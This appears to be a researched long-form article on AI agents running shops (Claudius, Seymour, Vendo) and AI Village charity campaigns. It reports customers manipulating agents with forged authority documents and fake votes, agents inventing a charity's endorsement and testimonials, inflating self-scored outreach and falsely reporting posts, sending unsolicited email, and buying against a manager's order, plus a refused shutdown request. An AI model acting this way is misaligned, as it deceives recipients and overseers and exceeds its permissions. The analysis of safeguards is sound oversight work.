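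Anthropic reports that firmer prompts also helped reduce unwise discounts, although Andon Labs' agents had ignored outright bans on them. The later models may have been more obedient, but the type of instruction may also matter. To obey a ban on discounts, the agent has to disappoint the person it is talking to, which goes against its training. Looking up a supplier's price is extra work on the customer's behalf, which a helpful assistant does readily.

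### How much did these changes help?

Anthropic reports that the shop's weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. At the end of August, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had yet made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. The shop therefore seems to have become reliably profitable in the autumn.

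Profit is an indirect measure of how often an agent gives things away, because the shop also changed what it sold. Branded stress balls from Clothius, the merchandise agent, sold well at a margin above 40%, according to The Decoder, although hats with the shop's own name sold at a loss of about 50%. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made logo-etched tungsten cubes much easier to sell at a profit. Cheaper etching can make a cube profitable even if the agent haggles as badly as before. Anthropic's profit chart also combines all locations, so profits from stress balls in one office could hide giveaways in another.

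Newer models may explain much of the improvement. Switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 was not enough on its own, since Sonnet 4 sold the Happy Hour credits. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the run of steady profits. Backlund told Latent Space in June 2026 that, with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius was generally better at not quoting prices that were too low and had less need of an AI manager to keep it in check. His account supports the idea that better models help, but it is an impression, and his company was also changing the software around the model.

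Losses could also have fallen simply because employees became less interested in deals. Suppose Claudius grants half of all discount requests. If requests fall from 40 a week to 10, discounts fall from 20 to 5 without any change in the agent. Anthropic has not published how many customers asked for discounts, so we can't rule this out. Employees did keep testing Claudius in other ways, such as trying to buy gold bars below their market value. Newcomers still found it easy to fool. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters outwitted both the old and the new setup.

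Anthropic had not added any new defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, such as a classifier (a separate program) to screen messages for them. Anthropic reported that Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that the more adversarial testers could still exploit it. One would expect this from these remedies, because looking up a price prevents losses that come from ignorance but does not help much when a customer has persuaded the agent that there is a good reason to sell below a cost it already knows.

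The evidence that the price and delivery check helped is fairly strong, even without a controlled comparison. Anthropic saw higher quotes and longer delivery estimates, and bored customers are unlikely to explain either. A better model might explain both, but it would still have needed the tools for looking up prices. The evidence for payment links and customer records is weaker. They prevent particular kinds of loss, but Anthropic has not published how large those losses were before or after the shop began using them.

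The effect of firmer prompts is even harder to assess, because a better model, an AI manager and customers who have stopped asking should also reduce discounts. Anthropic could separate the effects of the prompt and the model by replaying old Slack requests to the agent and changing only one of the two at a time. This would work best for short requests. In a long attempt at persuasion, each customer message depends on the agent's last reply, so the old messages soon stop making sense when a different agent is replying.

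### What Claudius refused from the start

Employees also tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances. Claudius denied these requests in the first phase, when it was also giving away chips and metal cubes.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests in general, so the shop's prompt did not have to cover them. Discounts are harder to judge than a request for a dangerous recipe, because shops routinely offer them and whether a particular one is a mistake depends on the item's cost, the margin and how many other people will want the same deal.

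Anthropic does not report how many harmful requests employees made or how long they persisted. A refusal after one or two messages is weak evidence of what would happen after ten, given Backlund's experience with long conversations. Claudius was also much worse at spotting ordinary business offences, as the onion contract and the $10 hourly wage later showed. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that a model will recognise an illegal act if asked about it directly, but may not notice when a customer is tricking it into committing one.

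## Did an AI manager restrain the shopkeeper, and could customers forge authority?

Customers argued with Claudius all day, and nobody in those conversations argued for profit. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried to fix this by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Petersson told Latent Space that they prompted it very hard to put profit first.

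Seymour set goals for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel. In one message that Anthropic reproduces, Seymour praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of target and said that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval and that no price could go below a 50% margin.

At a 50% margin, half the selling price is profit, so the shop has to charge at least twice what it paid. A metal cube that costs $80 would sell for $160. If Claudius then gave in and took off 25%, the customer would pay $120 and the shop would still make $40. The rule left room for mistakes, as long as the agents followed it.

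Some sales probably fell short of the required margin. The branded hats lost money, and the stress balls' margin, which The Decoder puts above 40%, may also have been too low. Anthropic dates neither the sales nor the rule, so some of those sales could have come before it. Seymour also made a small arithmetic error that a spreadsheet would have avoided. The same message gave a quarterly target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was actually $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more.

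### Eight approvals for every denial

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. Seymour turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many. The share it denied was therefore:

1 ÷ (1 + 8) = 1/9, or about 11%

More than 100 denials implies more than 800 approvals, so Claudius must have asked over 900 times.

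Seymour may have been useful as a manager even though it denied few requests. Claudius may have stopped proposing the silliest discounts because it would have to justify them, leaving mostly reasonable requests. That might explain how discounts fell so far while Seymour approved so many requests. Anthropic does not report how many of the approved requests were mistakes.

The refunds and store credits are harder to defend. Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and Anthropic points out that both gave up the whole revenue from a sale. A discount usually gives up only part of it. Suppose that a discount costs the shop $5 and that every other kind of concession costs $20. With invented starting numbers and Anthropic's reported changes, a month might look like this:

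| Concession | Before Seymour | After Seymour |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 40, costing $200 | 8, costing $40 |
| Free items | 10, costing $200 | 5, costing $100 |
| Refunds | 10, costing $200 | 30, costing $600 |
| Store credits | 5, costing $100 | 10, costing $200 |
| Total | 65, costing $700 | 53, costing $940 |

The shop makes fewer concessions but loses more money, though this result depends on the starting numbers. If it had begun with only two refunds and one store credit, the total cost would have fallen from $460 to $300. Some refunds must also have been justified, because a shop that can't deliver an order owes the customer the money, and a growing shop has more orders that can go wrong.

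Anthropic concluded that pressure from Seymour, the chief executive, "wasn't much help" and might have been a hindrance. It gave more credit to the procedures for checking prices, and suggested that the business may have started to make money despite Seymour.

### Why the manager made the same mistakes

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. Backlund told Latent Space that in a typical disagreement, Seymour would start out strict about margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two agents would end up with the same view.

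A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. If customers talked Claudius into 100 bad deals, a reviewer with different weaknesses might catch half of them. But each deal rests on a story that has already convinced Claudius's model, so a second copy of that model would probably believe most of the stories too, and might catch only ten.

Seymour also received each customer's story through Claudius, which had already sided with the customer. A reviewer given only the cost, price and quantity would have had no story to influence its decision. The 50% rule didn't need a language model, since ordinary software can compare two numbers.

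The agents were no better at checking each other's optimism. Andon Labs reports that when a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, an operations agent announced that it was starting its research and that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk". The chief executive agent congratulated it and repeated both claims, although the research had only just begun. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

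Petersson guesses that the models remain helpful assistants "deep down", however hard the operator prompts them to be capitalists. When two of them talk for hours, as these sometimes did overnight, their messages fill the context window and crowd out everything else.

In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that in months of working together, no operations agent had tried to overrule or sidestep its chief executive. But an agent could still act before reading an instruction. By spring 2026 the agents could buy from Amazon themselves, and Seymour told Claudius not to buy a certain item because Seymour would handle it. Claudius was already at the checkout and completed the order before it saw the message. It then reported the purchase directly below Seymour's instruction. Seymour complained that this was the third time.

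This episode suggests that the requirement to get Seymour's approval was only an instruction, which the software didn't enforce. If the software had held the payment until Seymour approved it, the order wouldn't have gone through even if Claudius had missed every message.

### An agent with a job of its own

Clothius, the merchandise agent, worked out better. It had its own tools for placing images on shirts, hats and other objects and ordering them. Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could then concentrate on food and drinks.

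Seymour had to judge requests that Claudius had already judged, whereas Clothius took over a whole category of requests from Claudius. Dividing the work by category can help even if both agents have the same weaknesses, because the second agent doesn't have to catch the first one's errors. Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches that shared some memory, so that one agent no longer had to switch between ten Slack conversations.

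The comparison isn't entirely fair to Seymour. Custom merchandise was among the most common requests, so Clothius started with existing demand and products that could carry a good margin. Backlund admitted that the company hadn't explored such arrangements enough to have firm rules about them. He said that with newer models, Seymour and Claudius divide the work quite well by themselves. Seymour takes on new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius handles daily requests. Andon Labs' later businesses also divide work by task. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a lead agent supervising others that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics.

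### The election

Seymour almost didn't become chief executive. The operators had asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new chief executive's name. According to Petersson, one voter who wanted "Jimmy Apples" convinced Claudius that Tim Cook of Apple had confirmed that every Apple employee supported the name. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it and called this revolutionary for democracy.

Anthropic reports that a staff member named Mihir suggested another candidate, "Big Dawg", and that a colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir, a human, was chief executive. The operators had to take back control and give the job to Seymour.

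In Petersson's slightly different account, the man persuaded Claudius that the vote was for the job itself, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned a day later. In both accounts, Claudius got a new boss through Slack messages alone, although Petersson recalls hundreds of them in the thread.

An online form that accepted one response per staff account would have given Apple no votes. But even a perfect count wouldn't have kept Mihir out of office if Claudius still misunderstood the question. The operators' control of the software settled the matter, because they could install Seymour whatever Claudius had announced.

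Another of Andon Labs' agents didn't even need an election. It created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

When Anthropic's employees grew bored of tricking Claudius, the company gave the setups from both phases to reporters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom for a three-week trial. Anthropic had no control over the customers there.

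Claudius was firm at first. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, quotes it telling a journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took about 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold an economic experiment called the "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", in which everything in the machine would be free on a Monday from noon until two.

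A two-hour giveaway costs a shop roughly the stock on its shelves, but another journalist removed the time limit by persuading Claudius that charging for goods at any time was against the newspaper's policy. This kind of trick was more damaging because Claudius only had to believe it had no choice, whereas Long had to convince it that free goods were a good idea. Prices dropped to zero, and reporters also talked Claudius out of selling only snacks. The shop then ordered the PlayStation after all, as well as the wine and the live fish.

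With so many customers, even a fairly resistant agent is likely to give in to somebody. If each of 70 people had a 5% chance of talking Claudius into making everything free, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 97%

Everyone else would then get free goods without having to try.

The newer setup included an AI manager, Seymour, which did what the operators had wanted by stopping the free promotion. It announced that it would wait for sales to come in. Long returned with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's decision-making power and temporarily halted all for-profit vending. Seymour resisted at first but eventually accepted the documents, and Claudius made everything free again.

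Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the shop finished more than $1,000 in the red. Logan Graham of Anthropic nevertheless saw "enormous progress". His view has some merit, since employees in the first phase won discounts with far less effort than 140 messages or a set of forged papers.

Seymour made Long's job harder, because she had to defeat a second agent, but she needed only more text to do it. Seymour's authority came from text in a prompt, and Seymour gave it up when another text claimed to revoke it. A human shop manager who received such a letter would phone a director to check. The operators could have given Seymour a way to do the same, since another of Andon Labs' agents had already messaged the company for guidance during its $1 sale. Only an answer through that channel should have counted as a decision by the board.

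### The hotel letter

*Fortune* magazine ran a similar trial before its conference for chief operating officers in June 2026. An Andon Labs agent called Vendo had to buy essential items for attendees in Scottsdale, Arizona. About 25 editors and reporters immediately tried to break it. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused to supply edible insects, firearms and marijuana, although marijuana is legal in Arizona.

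One editor had Claude write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead. The letter named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it. The Fortune (2026) conference programme describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude, so versions of the same model may have both forged the letter and rejected it.

This was a weaker test than the newsroom, although the result looks like a clear improvement. It involved fewer people, and Lichtenberg describes a single forged letter rather than a long campaign. Petersson said he was relieved, because it would be worrying if people could get illegal goods from AIs so easily. His comment suggests that the editor was using the letter to obtain something forbidden, in which case Vendo might have refused a genuine letter too. Claudius had turned down dangerous orders even while it was giving away tungsten.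 A forged letter asking for free soft drinks would have better tested whether Vendo could recognise false authority.

Vendo also mishandled ordinary orders. With dozens of requests coming in at once, it lost track of several and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Since Vendo couldn't reliably record its own purchases, it would be a poor choice to keep the record of who has approved what.

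### May a customer switch the agent off?

One *Fortune* staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, but Vendo refused. In response, Petersson smiled and speculated about a "self-preservation instinct".

Vendo may have refused simply because the request didn't come from its operator. As far as Vendo could tell, the person asking was one of 25 customers. If any customer could shut the agent down, one joker could have cancelled everybody else's orders. Vendo was right to refuse if that was its reason, just as a waiter should keep serving when a diner demands that the restaurant close.

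But Lichtenberg does not report why Vendo refused, and the refusal alone does not reveal the reason. An agent that refused in order to finish its task might also refuse the same request from Andon Labs. To find out, Andon Labs would have to make the request itself, through the channel it would really use. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs said it had seen no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. That offers some reassurance, but Vendo came almost a year later.

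It is also unclear how much say *Fortune* should have had. The magazine was hosting the trial, so a senior editor might reasonably have expected to be able to end it. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude ranks the parties whose instructions the model should follow, with Anthropic at the top. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that the document barely specifies the consequences for developers and users. Even a detailed ranking wouldn't have shown Vendo where each person in the chat belonged.

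Stopping an agent by mistake often does less harm than letting it continue by mistake, which is a reason to take requests to stop seriously from anyone. Any passenger can press the emergency stop on an escalator, but staff decide when it starts again. Under that rule, however, pranksters could keep a shop closed indefinitely. Vendo could instead have passed the request to Andon Labs and kept operating until it received an answer.

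The operator's off switch should not depend on the agent's consent. Andon Labs can stop the software from sending prompts to the model or carrying out its replies, or cancel the agent's means of payment, whether or not Vendo agrees.

### Checking authority outside the conversation

In the election and the newsroom, the agents decided whether to believe a claim of authority. An operator can make that decision instead, but it needs to know who is making a request (authentication) and what that person is allowed to do (authorisation).

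Slack gives each account a unique, permanent identifier, but two accounts can share a display name. The agent that promised the $5 MacBooks had seen only the name. The operator can use identifiers to list the people who may set prices to zero, suspend the manager or end the trial, and store the list where the agents can't edit it. When Claudius tries to do one of these things, the software sends a request to someone on the list and waits for that person to press a button from their own account. Long's documents could then have fooled both agents without getting any price set to zero.

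The software must check more than whether Claudius has permission to change prices. Claudius has that permission, so the forgery would succeed through it. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without the necessary powers tricks it into using its own on their behalf.

Newer models may be harder to trick, but that isn't a reason to skip these safeguards. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested 45 models by planting a made-up claim of authority in their memory, worded like a routine notice from an institution. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models never acted on such claims in more than 2,400 trials. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate for this kind of claim is very likely below 1 in 800. But the paper also reports a way around this resistance, and customers could keep looking for others.

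Resistance also depends on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its own policy in 62% of trials even without a false claim of authority. An operator that relies on a model's resistance can lose it by switching models, and Andon Labs had used six in its vending machines by August 2025. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. They found that some agents obeyed people other than their owners and were vulnerable to faked identities.

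A list of authorised people protects only the actions that require their approval. A customer can still ask for 10% off without impersonating anyone. If every small discount needed someone to press a button, a person would be running the shop again, so the operator has to reserve this check for changes that affect every customer or determine who is in charge.

Customers need a way to check authority too. Petersson once asked a vending agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, who made sure that its prices were fair. The agent invented a pricing and finance team of four and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. When Petersson asked for names, it made up Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez. A notice on the machine from Andon Labs, naming a real person to contact, would have let customers check such claims without relying on the agent.

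## How did charity agents come to contact strangers, and what stopped them?

The people who tricked Claudius came to its shop, but AI Village's agents had to seek people out, because they had no shop and many of the goals that Sage set them required donors, guests or users. The project grew out of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, to give 100 agents a computer each, let them pursue their own goals and stream everything they did.

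According to AI Village, each agent has a Linux computer, on which it may install anything, and a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. Agents can also use the account to sign in to many other websites, and some have joined Twitter, Substack and a merchandise service this way. Sage posts a goal in the group chat, usually on a Monday, and then tries not to intervene, typically sending one to four more messages during the week.

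### The first fundraiser and its visitors

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the first charity appeal, which began in April 2025, raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much of the work, including setting up the first donation page, posting on Twitter, sending out a press release and holding a question-and-answer session.

Anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Visitors got the agents to make arcade games, watch cat videos, plan a four-day trip to Warsaw and give maths lessons in Spanish. One suggestion led them to attempt a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography. Sage introduced chat moderation earlier than planned, but only after visitors had shown the need for it. The pranks continued despite moderation. According to AI Digest, the agents fell for an elaborate campaign about surging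 squirrel stocks during a merchandise contest that summer.

Some visitors were useful. Sonnet 3.7 made up an address for a thank-you email to a donor, then treated the failure as a technical fault until a person pointed out that the address wasn't real. Sage let the public write in the chat until August 2025, then closed it to see what the agents did by themselves. This removed the easiest way for strangers to divert the agents, but anyone could still email them, and the agents could still contact strangers.

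Websites provided some of that protection. Reddit suspended an agent running on OpenAI's o1 for being a bot. The Claude models refused to tick boxes labelled "I am not a robot", which kept them off some sites. In September 2025, these checks and various errors hindered the agents' attempt to recruit people for a psychology experiment, and the agents collected only 39 of the 126 responses they needed.

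### Three hundred emails

In October 2025, Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They built an online tool that checks whether somebody qualifies for government benefits and planned to advertise it on Reddit. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), Reddit's network security blocked every attempt, so Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered an immediate switch to emailing charities, which Reddit could not block. By the end of the day, the agents had contacted more than 50 organisations.

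Their next goal was to create a popular puzzle game. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* describes a five-day campaign of 120 to 150 emails to recipients including games journalists, schools and healthcare organisations' wellness programmes.

According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, all of the roughly 300 attempted emails across the two goals came from four Claude models. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

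The agents' own records look more successful. They counted no failed deliveries among 60 emails to healthcare organisations and six among 29 to technology and gaming contacts. That would make:

60 + (29 − 6) = 83 delivered

This is already more than a few dozen, even without the charities. But the agents counted an email as delivered if no failure notice came back, and some mail systems silently discard messages to addresses that don't exist. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who received an email.

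### How a refusal became an endorsement

Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, was the only charity to send a real answer to the emails about the benefits tool. Two of its representatives wrote separately to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the agents down. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because Heifer's reply was polite, Heifer must have read about the tool and reviewed it. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people trust a product. The others accepted this, and Kozobarich found that they then noted the supposed validation in memory as something to include in all future outreach.

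Over dozens of emails, the claim grew. AI Village's post collects examples:

| Agent | What it told other organisations | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable | Heifer had turned it down |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded | Another agent, o3, had run the test |
| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool | Heifer had not adopted it |
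| Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes | The agent made this up |
| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally | Opus had received its own refusal from Heifer |

Kozobarich reports that by the end, the agents were telling charities that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and that it had cut their screening time by 90%.

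Opus 4.1 had correctly understood Heifer's letter as a refusal. Its memory file contained both that refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof, yet it repeated the claim. AI Village found no agent that stated an intention to deceive in its reasoning, and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Whether the agents meant to deceive matters for fixing the models, but either way they used Heifer's name to promote an unproven tool, and a charity might have relied on the endorsement.

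The error also appears in the project's own history. AI Digest has a language model summarise each goal and warns that the summaries may contain mistakes. In the summary of the poverty goal, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had "at least reviewed the screener".

Correcting that one misunderstanding would not have made the agents' emails truthful. They had not misread any letter about the puzzle game, yet their emails about it usually began to include false claims after the first five to ten. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. It had emailed the wellness programmes of such organisations, so this may be another case of an agent treating its own approach as an endorsement. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and user numbers. AI Village considers Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest of the group. Its seven emails were accurate, but it may have sent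 too few for false claims to appear.

A person who approved each email separately could easily have missed all this. "Heifer International has validated our tool" looks ordinary in a marketing email, and only someone who had seen Heifer's reply would know it was false. The approver would have needed the evidence next to the draft, such as a link to the original message behind any claim about another organisation.

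### Acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents mostly chose to write thank-you emails, and sent hundreds to programmers, teachers and others.

The agents devised a procedure called "Law M" to confirm that they had sent an email. They checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the email appeared in the Sent folder. These checks couldn't show whether anybody was glad to get the email, which was the condition Sage had set. By Christmas Day, they had counted 157 acts. That week's summary includes one confirmed warm reply to the campaign, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business in Canada.

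One of that day's emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed how it happened from the public transcripts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. The agent announced at 18:37 UTC that it had found the address, and it sent the email six minutes later. In between, its sessions kept ending before it could finish, and it reported each step to the group chat.

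Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied to the email he received with the word "Stop". Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told Opus that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked it to confirm that it had raised the subject with the whole village.

Opus probably didn't read the two complaints until 26 December, after it had emailed Pike. AI Digest's summary places both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, half an hour before that email, which would mean Opus kept writing to people after reading a complaint. But Opus recorded emailing van Rossum at 18:28, and its message about the complaints mentions a policy that Sage introduced on 26 December.

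In November, the project's blog described the invented addresses as fortunate. Willison quotes the original wording, which AI Village has since changed, that the agents' fanciful nature "protects us as well". In December, a newer model could look up a real address and check that its email had gone out, so the earlier agents' mistakes no longer protected recipients.

### Willison's objection and Sage's reply

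Willison objected that Sage let agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that taking up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". He thought the blog post had missed this point by concentrating on errors, which he expected agents to make. He later made the same objection to the emails from Andon Labs' café.

Checking an email for accuracy does not address whether the recipient consented to it. The email to Pike described his career in some detail, and Willison did not say it contained any errors, so a perfect fact-checker would have approved it.

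He also criticised the sender name on the email, "Claude Opus 4.5". Some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. The email did link to AI Village and include a notice that the sender was an AI and that conversations with it were public. Neither the link nor the notice named a person to handle complaints, which may be why Abramov asked the agent to pass his on.

Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't really worked out what to do about it. For the run on 26 December, Sage changed the agents' prompt and messaged them, telling them not to send unsolicited email. He wrote that, in retrospect, Sage should probably have done this during the poverty goal. He defended the email accounts, saying Sage wanted to see how agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an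 event. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes him calling such observation "generally valuable and important".

Binksmith also thought the emails had wasted very little time. He has a point, since 157 people who each spent half a minute reading and deleting one would have lost about 79 minutes in total. But Pike was angry about being thanked by a machine at all, and if many operators reason as Binksmith did, the time adds up for recipients who get emails from all of them. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes AI agents that bombarded the website Futurism with requests for $20. The agents claimed they would otherwise be shut down, and some pretended to be children.

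Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor solution, because Sage could disable the agents' accounts instead. He then realised that some instruction was unavoidable, because the agents had free use of a computer and, without Gmail, could register for other free webmail in a browser.

He is right about an agent with an open internet connection, but the access restriction would still help. Opus emailed Pike from the account Sage had given it, for the goal Sage had set, without having to get around anything. If that account could only write to approved addresses, the email would have failed, and so would one from an agent that had forgotten the instruction. To get through, an agent would have to look for another way to send email. Opening a new account is harder than pressing "Send", since many providers ask for a phone number or use the tests that had already stopped these agents elsewhere.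 The restriction would also have blocked some useful email, such as a question to a venue about hosting an event.

### Did the instruction hold?

The agents immediately stopped their email campaigns and started preparing contributions to open-source software. Thirty-seven minutes after the ban on unsolicited email, Binksmith told them not to submit code or comments on GitHub either, and they stopped that work too. They wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form and spent the afternoon checking Gmail for a reply that did not come.

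This first test was easy because the instruction was minutes old and a member of staff was in the chat. The harder test was whether agents would still follow the instruction after months of compressed memories, with new goals and new models.

No later account describes another mass mailing to people on the scale of December's. In March 2026, however, Sage asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the village. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) records that within half an hour they had opened more than 20 "issues" on other agent projects. An issue is a public note on GitHub that asks a project's maintainers to look at something. It is technically neither a code submission nor a comment, but maintainers see it in the same notifications. The agents were hardly disobeying, since Sage's goal had invited contact with outside agents. But people maintain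 many of these projects, so contact with an AI can easily become contact with a person.

The agents' outreach is also hard to count because they repeatedly reported issues that turned out not to exist, and they later had to check which of their 30 or more attempts were real.

### The second fundraiser

In April 2026, the agents produced far more for the Doctors Without Borders appeal than they had the year before. AI Digest lists a 29-page campaign website, two YouTube videos, two games and a collaborative poem that would unlock at $500. The agents raised $510 from 17 donors.

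The public could no longer write in the chat, but one supporter, Minuteandone, kept sending corrections. They told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and complained that a tool for generating thank-you letters felt like lying because the agents hadn't written the letters. The agents fixed such problems quickly. Kozobarich notes that rules against cold contact made outreach harder for the agents, but also that the agents put more effort into proving the appeal was genuine than into finding donors.

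The agents did appeal for donations in public posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) announced the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, and began by identifying itself as one of a group of AI agents run by AI Digest. In the forum's open thread for that quarter, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported $65 from two donors. These appeals were also unsolicited, but such posts are much less intrusive than an email. Readers can see from the account name that a bot wrote them and can scroll past or vote them down, and the forum's moderators can remove them.

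Most of the promotion went to other AIs. AI Village describes ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the comments:

187,270 ÷ 187,460 ≈ 99.9%

That is about 56 comments for every post on the site. Everyone else had written 190 comments in total. Kimi K2.6, which joined near the end of the appeal, also started spamming message boards for agents.

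None of these comments broke a rule against unsolicited email, but it is unclear whether the agents had learned anything from Christmas. In December, they counted the emails they sent when they should have asked whether anyone wanted them. On ClawPrint, Opus again produced a huge number of messages with little sign that anyone wanted them. The move was still an improvement, because it probably spared many people from unwanted messages. But someone has to run and pay for a site like ClawPrint, and its other writers had to share it with Opus. The agents also gained little, since the AIs reading the comments were unlikely to donate.

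An instruction that names a channel, such as email, leaves an agent free to do the same thing through another channel. For this reason, Binksmith had to add GitHub to his instruction within the hour on 26 December. He could keep adding channels, or he could base the rule on who receives a message and whether they would want it. Agents find that kind of judgment much harder, as the thank-you emails had shown.

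### Asking permission

In mid-April, partway through the appeal, Sage gave the agents the tool they now use to request approval to contact people. An agent names the recipient and provides the text. A bug lost every request made on the first day, and approvals were slow after that.

According to AI Village's FAQ, agents also need approval to post on websites meant mainly for people. Staff approve a request only if the message should provide "substantial value" to its recipient. Sage adopted this test because agents often overestimated the value of their outreach or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first, or to contact AIs outside the village.

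These rules address Willison's main objection, because a person now decides whether an agent may contact a stranger. They also cover many channels. But the exemption for AIs depends on the agent knowing who will read a message, and the GitHub issues show that this is not always clear. The tool also works only if agents use it and accept the answer.

AI Digest reports that staff refused DeepSeek-V3.2's proposals to contact several projects, including Processing and p5.js, which make software for creative coding. The agent had long aimed to build relationships with agents outside the village, and it awarded itself points for them. Other agents repeatedly warned that scoring relationships would turn them into something like a sales database, and DeepSeek-V3.2 apologised but kept counting. It also emailed unsolicited offers of mentorship, which most recipients ignored and several agents opted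 out of.

GitHub had already suspended the agents' entire organisation account in June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), and the agents temporarily couldn't publish changes to a website of first-aid guides. The reason for the suspension is not public. The agents had just judged that almost nobody was reading the guides, so the interruption did little harm, but suspending a whole account stops useful work as well as any nuisance activity.

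In September, DeepSeek-V3.2 turned its outreach to the maintainers of open-source projects. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an article from a news site written by AI models, compares the agent's messages with its logs and GitHub's public pages. On 16 September, the agent reported commenting on ForwardDiff.jl, a mathematics library, but its script had only printed the words "EXECUTING NOW". The next day, it raised its "relationship quality" score from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in under four hours, although its logs show no outside reply in that time. It had credited itself with seven comments that two other accounts had written before it posted anything. It later cut its score to about 30.

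The logs record links to three comments that the agent apparently posted, but all three links now lead to a "not found" page. Someone may have deleted the comments, or GitHub may have hidden them. It is also unclear whether Sage had approved the comments. The Stochastic Parrot describes the outreach as an assignment, while AI Digest calls it self-directed. If the outreach was self-directed and the agent never asked for approval, the agent broke the rule.

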